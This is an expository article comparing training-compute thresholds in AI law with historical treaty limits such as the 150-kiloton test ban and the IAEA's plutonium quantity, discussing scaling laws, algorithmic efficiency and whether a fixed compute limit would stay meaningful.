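# Training-compute thresholds compared with durable and fragile treaty limits

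## What compute thresholds are, and what it means for a treaty limit to last

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of arithmetic used to train an artificial intelligence model, at which a legal consequence begins. The European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once it has been trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and three American states attach safety duties to models above 10^26. Governments began writing these thresholds into law in October 2023. Researchers and campaigners have since proposed including them in international agreements, in some cases as outright bans on larger training runs. Nobody knows how well a compute threshold would work in a treaty, because no treaty has yet contained one, and older treaties that limited ships, missiles or explosions by some measured quantity had very mixed results.

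### What the number counts

A developer trains a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of stored numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. These adjustments are made through multiplications and additions, each of which is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

The laws set a threshold in total FLOP, which is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the measure of speed that chip makers advertise. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. A cluster of 16,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second reaches 10^25 operations in about eighteen days. Half as many chips take thirty-six days, and under the law the two runs count the same.

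Developers can work out the total in advance. For most language models engineers use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or fragment of a word in the training text. Passing one token through the model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two FLOP, and calculating how to correct each parameter afterwards takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a little over the European threshold. The developer can calculate this total before renting any chips.

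The rule covers a single large training run, but developers do much more to a model before release. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* found no agreed standard for measuring the total compute used. Most published estimates count only the final large run, while the EU also counts fine-tuning (later training on narrower material) and the generation of synthetic training data.

### Why regulators settled on it

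Ideally, a regulator would single out the most dangerous models by measuring danger, but testing what a model can do requires a finished model, and by then the developer may already be running it inside the company. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives four reasons for instead counting the operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate the number before training and know it before release. Outsiders can check it, because a company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, without reading the customer's code. The number rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms, and it also rises, at least roughly, with capability.

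Most of the problems come from that last reason. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises, a pattern described by scaling laws. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress, but the jumps may still matter for tasks where only a correct answer is useful. Some dangerous models are also small. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to find the most toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including some known chemical agents.

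Erben and colleagues accept that the link between compute and capability is loose and has weakened as developers find gains outside the main training run. They still judge training compute the best proxy available before deployment, because the alternatives do worse on the other criteria. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reaches a similar position, on the condition that regulators treat the threshold as a filter that prompts further review. Such a filter can tolerate quite a lot of error, as long as someone carries out the review.

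### The numbers in law

| Instrument | Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Status in December 2026 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Adopted 2024, duties since August 2025 | In force | Presumption of systemic risk: notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| European Commission guidelines | 10^23 | July 2025 | In use, not binding | Indicates a "general-purpose" model: technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content |
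| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data) | October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | Reports to the federal government on training, safety tests and security |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | 2024 | Vetoed | Safety duties on developers |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports |
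| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | 2025 | Enacted, applies from January 2027 | Safety framework, incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | 2026 | Enacted | Safety duties on frontier developers |

The European threshold is flexible. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a consolidated text that includes the amendments of July 2026, puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", and still presumes that it does if its training compute exceeds 10^25. The Commission can also put a model in that class whatever its compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and it must amend the threshold when the state of the art requires it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models that break the rules, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

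The lower European threshold, 10^23, comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission uses it to identify general-purpose models, together with a second test of whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text. It chose 10^23 as roughly the compute used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large body of data. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* records that the Commission's draft, published three months earlier, set the threshold at 10^22. The tenfold change suggests that much judgement goes into such figures, even though they look like measurements.

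Europe and the United States also set their thresholds to cover different models. Europe's threshold of 10^25 covered existing models, such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. President Biden's order was written for the next generation. Its threshold of 10^26 was about five times GPT-4's training compute, by the estimate in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, and so above every model then on the market. The state laws adopted the higher figure, so they also leave out most existing models.

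In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed threshold regimes in September 2026 and found that they all tie their obligations to training, and none to the compute a trained model uses to answer. His survey omits the American state laws, whose thresholds also count operations used in training.

No treaty limits training compute. In late November 2026 the EU was still trying to start negotiations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Brussels had renewed its push for a global AI pact after the American midterm elections but had not yet won over President Trump. Any judgement about whether such a limit would last therefore has to rely on domestic law, proposals, measurements of AI progress and treaties about other things.

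### Reporting lines and ban lines

Every threshold in the table is a reporting line. A developer who crosses it must notify someone, run tests or accept oversight, and may then carry on. A ban line is a threshold above which nobody may train. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes proposals for tiered systems in which the top tier is closed to everyone, with narrow exceptions such as an international safety consortium or a developer with strong evidence that its model is safe. Licensing schemes fall between a reporting line and a ban, depending on how freely the authority grants permits. An American bill of 2024, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, would have placed few requirements on smaller models and required developers to get a permit before training or deploying larger ones.

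Errors in a compute threshold matter more when it triggers a ban than when it triggers reporting. If the threshold is too low and catches a harmless model, a reporting rule takes up some of the developer's staff time, while a ban prevents the model from being built, along with whatever good it would have done. If the threshold is too high and misses a dangerous model, a regulator with a reporting rule may have other powers to fall back on, as the Commission has under Article 51, but a ban that consists only of a number has no fallback. Developers also have a stronger motive to get under a ban threshold, because they gain permission to build the model rather than relief from paperwork. So evidence that a reporting threshold works passably well with a rough number is weak evidence that a ban threshold would.

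### Two senses of lasting

A treaty limit lasts in law if the number stays in force and the parties obey it, and in meaning if the number still separates what its drafters intended it to separate. People who call a treaty durable usually mean that it lasts in law, but a limit can last in one sense and not the other.

Suppose two countries agree in 2030 to ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP, because every model able to plan a certain kind of attack has so far needed more than that. Inspectors visit the data centres each year and correctly find no violations. By 2036, better methods allow a university to train a model with 10^26 FLOP that can easily plan the attack, and several firms soon do the same. Every model in both countries is below the limit, including the dangerous ones, so inspectors can't use the limit to tell which models are dangerous.

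The threshold of 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110 lost its legal force for political reasons before any known model had crossed it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, which takes account of the revocation, counted no known model above the threshold.

Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is somewhere in between. It remains in force, but Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The article also reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Something similar happened at 10^23 FLOP, which two models had exceeded by 2017 and more than 200 had exceeded by the time of the law-journal count. The compute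 used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that pace, a threshold set at the frontier falls a factor of ten behind in about a year and a half.

Whether a compute threshold has failed when many models exceed it depends on what the drafters wanted it to do. Erben and colleagues recommend using a threshold to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models of the day, and advise against using it to track a set level of capability over time. If the aim is to pick out the leading models, a threshold of 10^25 no longer works once a hundred models exceed it, and the remedy is to raise it. A ban threshold would normally be meant to keep everyone below some level of danger. It no longer works when efficiency gains bring that danger within reach of smaller training runs, and the remedy is to lower it. Technical progress can make both changes necessary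 over the same years. A treaty that used one number for both purposes could not make both changes, so its parties would have to decide which purpose they cared about more.

### Three features that might help a limit last

Stable physics, clear counting rules and easy revision often get the credit when an older treaty limit held. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is a useful check on that list because it draws on more than a century of attempts at arms control, including failures. They divide the conditions for success into desirability and feasibility. Desirability is how much states want the weapon, weighed against how much they fear or abhor it. In their account, feasibility depends on how clear the rule is, whether states can comply and verify that others do, and how many states have to join.

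Stable physics means that a fixed natural relation ties the limited quantity to the harm. A kiloton of yield is the same amount of energy no matter who builds the bomb or when. Drafters who limit such a quantity need not predict how technology will develop, which history suggests they do badly. In three cases, the rules stayed the same while technology or tactics changed. Before the First World War, states outlawed poison gas released from projectiles, but at the Second Battle of Ypres Germany released chlorine from canisters, which the text allowed. The Hague Convention of 1907 prohibited the bombing of "undefended" cities, on an assumption about air defence that bombers soon made obsolete. Maritime law required a submarine to surface and give warning before it sank a merchant ship. Germany at first tried to comply, but found that even a lightly armed merchant ship could threaten a surfaced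 submarine.

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers prohibits laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness but sets no limit on a laser's power. Lamberth and Scharre judge that it has worked so far. Drafters who distrust their own forecasts can therefore write a rule about a technology's purpose instead of a numerical limit. That looks harder for general-purpose AI models, because developers do not build them for any one use, which may be part of the reason numerical thresholds appeal.

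Clear counting rules are agreed methods for deciding what goes into the total and how to measure it. They serve two of Lamberth and Scharre's conditions, clarity and verification, and also affect the ability to comply. Rules that a state can break by accident are hard to keep. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both held back from bombing cities, until German bombers flew off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain retaliated against Berlin, and the restraint ended. A compute limit with vague counting rules would create a similar risk, because two honest laboratories could count the same training run differently and one of them would appear to have cheated.

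A treaty limit can be clear without being simple. In wartime, states have generally complied better with total bans than with rules that have exceptions, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept up several treaties with intricate rules about which weapons each side could build. Those treaties had the advantages of needing only two parties and restricting what states built in peacetime. A limit on training would also apply in peacetime, but it might need more than two parties, depending on how many countries can assemble the chips needed.

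The scholarship gives less support for easy revision, meaning a procedure that lets the parties change the number without renegotiating the treaty. Lamberth and Scharre do not include it among their conditions. The case for it is inferred from the failures they describe, in which agreements such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty worked for a time and then collapsed as technology or politics changed. A way to adjust the terms might have saved some such agreements from changes in technology. Work on AI thresholds is more emphatic. Both *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* and Erben and colleagues call for a standing mechanism to update the figure, but they are concerned with domestic or EU law, where one authority can make the change. Between rivals, the stronger party can use easy revision to move the number in its favor. Easy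 revision can also make it harder for each side to know where the other will stop, which is part of the value of a limit.

The features are related. A limit based on stable physics seldom needs revision, but other limits need it often, perhaps more often than states can agree on anything. If training compute turns out to lack that stable basis, much will depend on how readily the limit can be revised.

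Even all three together would not be enough. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. States have largely given up chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which cause far more suffering, because nuclear weapons bring unique political advantages. They also find that fear of retaliation in kind does more to make states comply than an agreement's legal status. Many militaries already regard AI as a decisive technology, and a well-drafted threshold would do little to change that. A weapon's value also makes the historical record harder to interpret, since a limit with a clear physical basis and good counting rules may have lasted mainly because nobody badly wanted to exceed it. Few treaties are available for comparison, and scholars identified their helpful features after learning which treaties had survived. A match between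 those features and compute thresholds is therefore only a modest reason to expect durability.

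## Stable physics: what the number measures and what it stands for

A numerical limit depends on two links. The measurement link connects the number in the text to a quantity that someone can measure, and the danger link connects that quantity to the harm the drafters feared. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, for example, depends on radar guns reading correctly and on faster cars doing more harm. Either link can fail on its own. The radar gun may be miscalibrated, or ice may make the road deadly at 30.

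A kiloton and a kilogram are the same everywhere, but that doesn't guarantee that an outsider can measure them, or that a given number of them always marks the same danger. People who credit physics with the durability of nuclear limits tend to treat these two links as one. Two nuclear limits, one on the size of test explosions and one on quantities of plutonium, had trouble with one link or the other.

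### The 150-kiloton test limit

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A companion treaty of 1976 set the same limit for individual explosions for industrial purposes such as excavation, so that neither country could disguise a larger weapon test as engineering.

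The 150-kiloton figure came out of hurried bargaining inside the American government. According to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Before the Soviets could answer, Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, raised the offer to 150 because he had learned overnight that the defense secretary would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 probably won because it disturbed the American weapons program least and removed a possible Soviet advantage, since large tests in Nevada caused damage in Las Vegas while the Soviet Union had an isolated site in the Arctic.

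The military purpose of the limit was to hold back the development of large new warheads, but it did this only weakly from the start. After signing the treaty, the United States tested prototypes at two to seven times the permitted yield before it took effect in 1976. Each side assumed that the other had done the same. More accurate missiles then made high-yield tests less important, and weapons scientists got better at extrapolating from smaller ones. The limit stayed at 150 kilotons but prevented less and less weapons development. A compute threshold would have much the same problem if developers learned to use permitted training runs to produce capabilities that had once required prohibited ones.

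### How different rock came to look like cheating

Under the original arrangements, each government planned to judge the other's tests mainly from seismic waves. The Americans did this in two steps. They measured P waves, the compressional waves that usually reach a seismic station first, and turned them into a magnitude:

magnitude = log(largest amplitude ÷ wave period) + correction for distance

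They averaged the magnitudes from many stations, then converted the average into a yield with a curve fitted to explosions of known size. Those explosions had taken place in Nevada and at a French site in the Sahara. For large tests in hard rock at Nevada, Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the curve as:

log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95

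Because both scales are logarithmic, an error of a quarter of a magnitude unit doubles the estimated yield.

The upper mantle under Nevada is hot and absorbs P waves. The mantle under the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, absorbs much less, so an explosion of the same size there produces a stronger signal abroad. American scientists had good warning of the problem. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the Nevada curve gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

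Evernden and Marsh show the size of the effect using Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and are barely affected by deep rock at long periods. For 33 Soviet tests, the Nevada P-wave curve gave yields three to four times as large as the Rayleigh waves did. A separate estimate from P-wave travel times put the necessary correction for Semipalatinsk at 0.45 magnitude units.

For a Soviet test of magnitude 6.2, the curve gives about 630 kilotons without that correction. Subtracting 0.45 from the magnitude lowers the estimate to about 170 kilotons. The US government subtracted 0.2, which gives about 355 kilotons, more than twice the legal limit.

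The Air Force center that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet explosions well above 150 kilotons as soon as the limit took effect in 1976. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the center's scientific panel agreed unanimously that its estimates needed correcting, but recommended a correction about half as large as the data suggested. According to Van der Vink and Paine, the panel wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests, and accepted that some legal ones would appear to exceed the limit. Evernden and Marsh write that the government never explained its choice.

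Some critics thought that even the small correction was a favor to Moscow. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that Carter's officials had introduced it to avoid confronting the Soviet Union, and had thereby made tests of around 300 kilotons count as legal. The Rayleigh waves are strong evidence against that reading, because they supported the larger correction independently of the Nevada P-wave curve. Even with the full correction, though, the estimates for five of the largest Soviet explosions were between about 155 and 195 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit. Evernden and Marsh thought that local rock or small errors in the curve might explain the excess, and van der Vink and Paine found the scatter consistent with tests at or below the limit. The treaty's accompanying documents also allowed for one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

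From 1981 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Hafemeister, who led the State Department's technical work on testing in 1987, recalls in *Presidential Report to the Congress* (2005) that the agencies split three to three that year because they disagreed about the value of the correction. President Reagan broke the tie in favor of the charge. Hafemeister believes that politics shaped the process, because accusing the Soviets of cheating relieved the pressure to join Mikhail Gorbachev's call to end all testing. Van der Vink and Paine agree, but Paine was hardly neutral. He worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site.

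Officials also overstated the significance of the measurement error. They described American estimates as accurate to a factor of two, which meant that 95 percent of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 might therefore have been 300, twice the limit. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of reading 150 or lower, and about the same chance of reading above 600. A government planning to cheat could not control whether the error would make its test look smaller or larger. Analysts could also have reduced the error by combining estimates from different kinds of wave. Three independent methods, each accurate to a factor of two, are together accurate to a factor of about 1.5.

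The treaty's protocol already contained a remedy. It required the two countries to exchange data, including the yields of two past tests for each geologically distinct area, so that each could calibrate its curve to the other's rock. But the exchange was to follow ratification, and senators held back from ratifying partly because they doubted the measurements. The lack of exchanged data was part of the reason the measurements stayed poor.

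In 1988 the two governments broke this circle with the Joint Verification Experiment. Each set off one nuclear explosion at its own site, Nevada in August and Semipalatinsk in September, with the other's scientists present to measure it. The Americans wanted to promote an on-site method called CORRTEX, in which a cable runs down a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens indicates the yield. On the day of the second test, the White House said in a statement that the experiments had demonstrated the method's effectiveness (Reagan Library, 1988).

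The results were more favorable to seismology than the White House's assessment had been. In Nevada, according to a newspaper report that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX gave 155 to 163 kilotons for an American test that American officials insisted was legal. The Soviet press agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons. For the Kazakh test, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) combined body and surface waves in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* and got 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site figures. Their 95 percent uncertainty was a factor of 1.62, well below two.

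In 1990 the Bush administration withdrew the finding of "likely" violations, though it still told Congress that "past evidence suggested" some tests had been too large. Ratification followed on 11 December 1990, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes to the success of the experiments. The science of the correction had changed little since the 1970s, but both sides had now measured explosions in each other's rock, and relations had improved. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* reports that Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, valued the personal contact with American physicists more than the monitoring procedures.

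### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The argument over plutonium has been about how the amount relates to the danger. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons, so it needs to decide how large a loss should worry it. It uses a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. Nobody disputes what a kilogram is, but the amount of plutonium a weapon needs depends on its designers' skill.

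In 1994 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine argued on behalf of the Natural Resources Defense Council that the IAEA's figures reflected an earlier stage of weapon design. Better designs needed less material, so Cochran and Paine wanted the agency to cut its values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eightfold. A later paper from the same organization, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, repeats that the official values are not technically valid or defensible.

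According to press coverage in the week of the original report, the agency conceded that its plutonium figure was too high. The figure is partly defensible under the agency's formal definition, which treats the significant quantity as approximate and allows for material lost in conversion and manufacture. The agency also warns against confusing it with a critical mass. These points do not fully answer Cochran and Paine, because the allowance for losses would have to be very generous to explain a factor of eight.

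The IAEA kept the figure anyway, and the 2022 edition of its glossary still gives 8 kilograms. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisited an earlier critique of the safeguards after about fifteen years and found that the agency's detection goals had not changed, though they were no longer universally applied.

The figure has probably lasted partly for practical reasons. A lower one would require inspectors to detect smaller losses, at greater cost, and the member states that pay for inspections would have to agree to it. The figure also carries less legal weight than it seems to. It guides inspectors' effort, and a country that diverted 5 kilograms to a weapon would still break its safeguards agreement. It is therefore closer to a reporting threshold than to a ban threshold, which makes an error in it easier to tolerate. If Cochran and Paine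 are right, the number has stayed in law for more than thirty years after it stopped representing the amount needed for a weapon. The limit in a ban on large training runs could become too high in the same way, because better technique lowers the amount needed to do harm.

### What an operation measures

Training compute has a consistent unit of measurement. A multiplication is the same operation on any chip in any country, and local geology doesn't distort the total, as it can distort seismic estimates of a nuclear test's yield. People agree on what an operation is, though they disagree about which ones to count. The weakness so far is self-reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that regimes in Europe, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check.

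The danger link is much looser. It relies on scaling laws, which researchers obtain by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, or prediction error. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens of text. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text, because nobody can fully predict what people write. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at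 0.28.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the formula gives it a loss, or prediction error, of 1.84. Using ten times the compute, split evenly between a larger model and more text, lowers the loss to 1.80. The tenfold gap between the European threshold and the American ones therefore corresponds to a 2 to 3 percent reduction in loss. The larger model typically assigns the correct next token a probability of 16.6 percent, compared with 15.9 percent for the smaller one.

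These figures are extrapolated beyond the study, whose largest models had about 16 billion parameters. Even inside that range, the constants are estimates. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reconstructed the study's data and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. Their own estimate of B was about five times as large. The constants also apply only to one set of training methods and one body of text. A developer with better data or a better design gets a lower loss from the same compute.

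A more serious problem for a treaty is that the formula predicts loss, while the treaty is concerned with harm. Loss is the average prediction error over all kinds of text, and the passages that bear on a dangerous skill, such as finding flaws in software, make up a small part of that text. Two models with the same loss can differ considerably in that skill if one was trained on more computer code. The formula also covers only the main training run, before a developer teaches the model to follow instructions or use tools. Harm also depends on who can get the model, what safeguards surround it and how well prepared the potential victims are. A scaling law can help a developer decide whether a larger run is worth the money, but a regulator who wants to know whether a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help plan an attack has to test it.

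The scaling law and the Nevada curve are both lines that researchers fitted to past results on logarithmic scales and others then applied elsewhere. But the Nevada curve was part of the measurement link, and scientists could check it against a bomb's true yield by laying a cable next to the bomb. The scaling law is part of the danger link, and no comparable check exists because there is no agreed unit of dangerous capability. The rock at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, also doesn't change, so once geophysicists had the right correction for it, that correction remained right. The relation between compute and capability shifts whenever developers improve their methods.

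### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

Two papers from 2024 disagree about how much this matters. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker, who then ran the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast. She concluded that thresholds as governments had written them would probably fail to reduce risk. She pointed to small recent models that outperformed much larger older ones. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 beat Falcon 180B, which had more than twenty times as many parameters and had come out less than a year before.

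That comparison is a little less damaging than it looks, because training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as parameters. Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so the smaller model took roughly a fifth of the compute, rather than the twentieth implied by parameters alone. A fivefold error in under a year is still large for a legal threshold. Hooker recommended that governments that insist on thresholds adjust them as the field changes, for instance by covering a fixed top share of each year's models, and combine compute with other indicators of risk.

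Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler published their defence, *Training Compute Thresholds*, two months before her paper, so it answers her kind of objection rather than the paper itself. They accepted that compute is a crude proxy for risk but argued that it makes a good first filter, because regulators can obtain the figure early and cheaply, and because most models below the threshold don't merit the expense of a closer look. They said regulators should then use evaluations and other evidence to decide what a developer must do.

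The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Hooker argues against training compute as a measure of risk, while Heim and Koessler defend it as a way to choose which models to examine. The main question is how often a compute threshold misses a model that should have been examined, because later evaluation can't correct that mistake if nobody evaluates the model.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which by the company's own tests roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then among the leading models, in mathematics and programming. R1 was built on DeepSeek's V3, which used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3, a third of the European threshold, and the further training that produced R1 is unlikely to have closed the gap. A filter based on compute alone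 would have missed one of the most capable models of its day. The European Commission can designate such a model even though it falls below the threshold, but only after someone has noticed it.

Later in 2025 Heim himself conceded that the link between compute and capability has weakened, in a Joint Research Centre study he wrote with Erben and two others. Besides gains from extra computation at the time of answering, they mention synthetic data, self-play (in which a model learns from its own attempts) and updates so frequent that outsiders can hardly tell a new model from a revised one. They also say that their recommendations would probably have been different had they written a year earlier. That is a poor sign for a threshold that a treaty would have to hold steady for a decade.

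In 2026, Ansari called three assumptions behind Europe's 10^25 threshold problematic: that regulators can reliably measure or obtain the compute figure, that the threshold separates high-risk systems from lower-risk ones, and that it will stay useful as the field advances. He notes that Erben and colleagues want it raised to 10^26. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the European threshold by mid-2025. The threshold was too high to cover R1, yet it now covers many models that are no longer exceptional.

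Hooker has made the stronger case on whether compute measures risk, and Heim and Koessler on the practical question of what else a regulator could use. Illinois adopted the 10^26 threshold in 2026, two years after Hooker's paper, and nobody has yet found another figure that authorities can know before a model exists and check from outside. Legislators may copy one another, so the number's spread is only modest evidence that it works. The defence of compute thresholds has also narrowed. Erben and colleagues advise using compute only to find the ten to twenty most advanced models, which gives up the claim that any particular number of operations marks a particular level of danger.

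That retreat does little harm to a reporting threshold, provided that someone keeps updating the number. It is a much more serious problem for a ban threshold, because being among the twenty most advanced models is not in itself a reason to prohibit a model, and some models will always be in that group however safe the field becomes. A ban needs an amount of compute that corresponds to a level of danger, and scaling laws do not provide one.

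## How efficiency gains change what a fixed number means

Suppose drafters got round this problem by testing every model on the market, finding the smallest training run that had produced a particular dangerous skill, and writing its compute into a treaty. The number would be right when they signed, but it would soon start to go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get the same skill from fewer operations. They clean up the training text, change the model's design, or train it on the answers of a stronger model. Researchers call the combined effect algorithmic efficiency, although better data may account for much of it.

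### The arithmetic of erosion

Let C₀ be the training compute a capability needs on the day of signature, and g the factor by which efficiency grows each year. After t years the same capability needs

C(t) = C₀ ÷ g^t

The requirement has fallen tenfold once g^t reaches 10, which takes

t = ln(10) ÷ ln(g) years

In December 2023, European negotiators agreed on the AI Act, which includes a training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. If a capability needed exactly that much compute in 2023, three published rates of efficiency growth give very different requirements for 2026.

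| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold | FLOP needed in 2026 for what took 10^25 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 16 | 10 months | 2.4 × 10^21 |

If g is 3, a developer who uses 10^25 FLOP in 2026 can train a model as capable as one that would have needed 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023. That larger figure is the 2026 run's effective compute. A developer who stays just below a fixed limit can therefore build a more capable model every year.

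These figures illustrate the formula and shouldn't be read as forecasts. The formula needs a single rate that holds for three years, for every skill and for training runs of every size, and there is evidence against each of those conditions. The results from the two faster rates also look too low, since both fall below 10^23, the amount the European Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. With 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP a developer could train a one-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, and it would be surprising if that model could do everything the leading models of 2023 could. The danger from a given skill can also change. Erben and colleagues point out that society adapts, partly by using other AI models for defence, so a skill can become less dangerous while it becomes cheaper to produce.

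### Three estimates of the rate

The figure of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for about 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, each scored on how well it predicted text from Wikipedia or from an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They then fitted a scaling law with one addition, which was to let every parameter and every training token count for more as the years passed:

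effective parameters = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

effective tokens = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

N and D are the actual numbers of parameters and tokens, Y is the year of publication, and Y₀ is a base year. The fitted values of a and b show how fast effective compute would grow if actual compute stayed the same. On this measure, the compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95 percent interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of about 6.4 to 1.8 a year.

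That result covers a period that ended in 2023. It leaves out everything developers do after the main training run, and it concerns prediction error rather than useful skills. The statistical model also treats all developers as equally advanced at any given date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by one of the researchers behind the 2024 study, concedes that this assumption is clearly false. It cites a critique by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Taken literally, that would reduce a factor of 3 a year to about 1.1, and a fixed number would need almost twenty years to lose a factor of ten. The essay also uses updated data to give a wider interval for the original estimate, from 1.5 to 64 a year.

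Other estimates are close to 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a figure of about 3 that researchers calculated from the prices of open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

A rate of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They wanted to measure capability instead of prediction error, but most tests of capability become too easy within a year or two, so no single test covers a long period. Their solution was to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 published scores:

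score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100 percent, and α controls how steep it is. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Since many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, a computer can find the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores.

They then related capability to training compute, F:

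C = k × ln(F) + b

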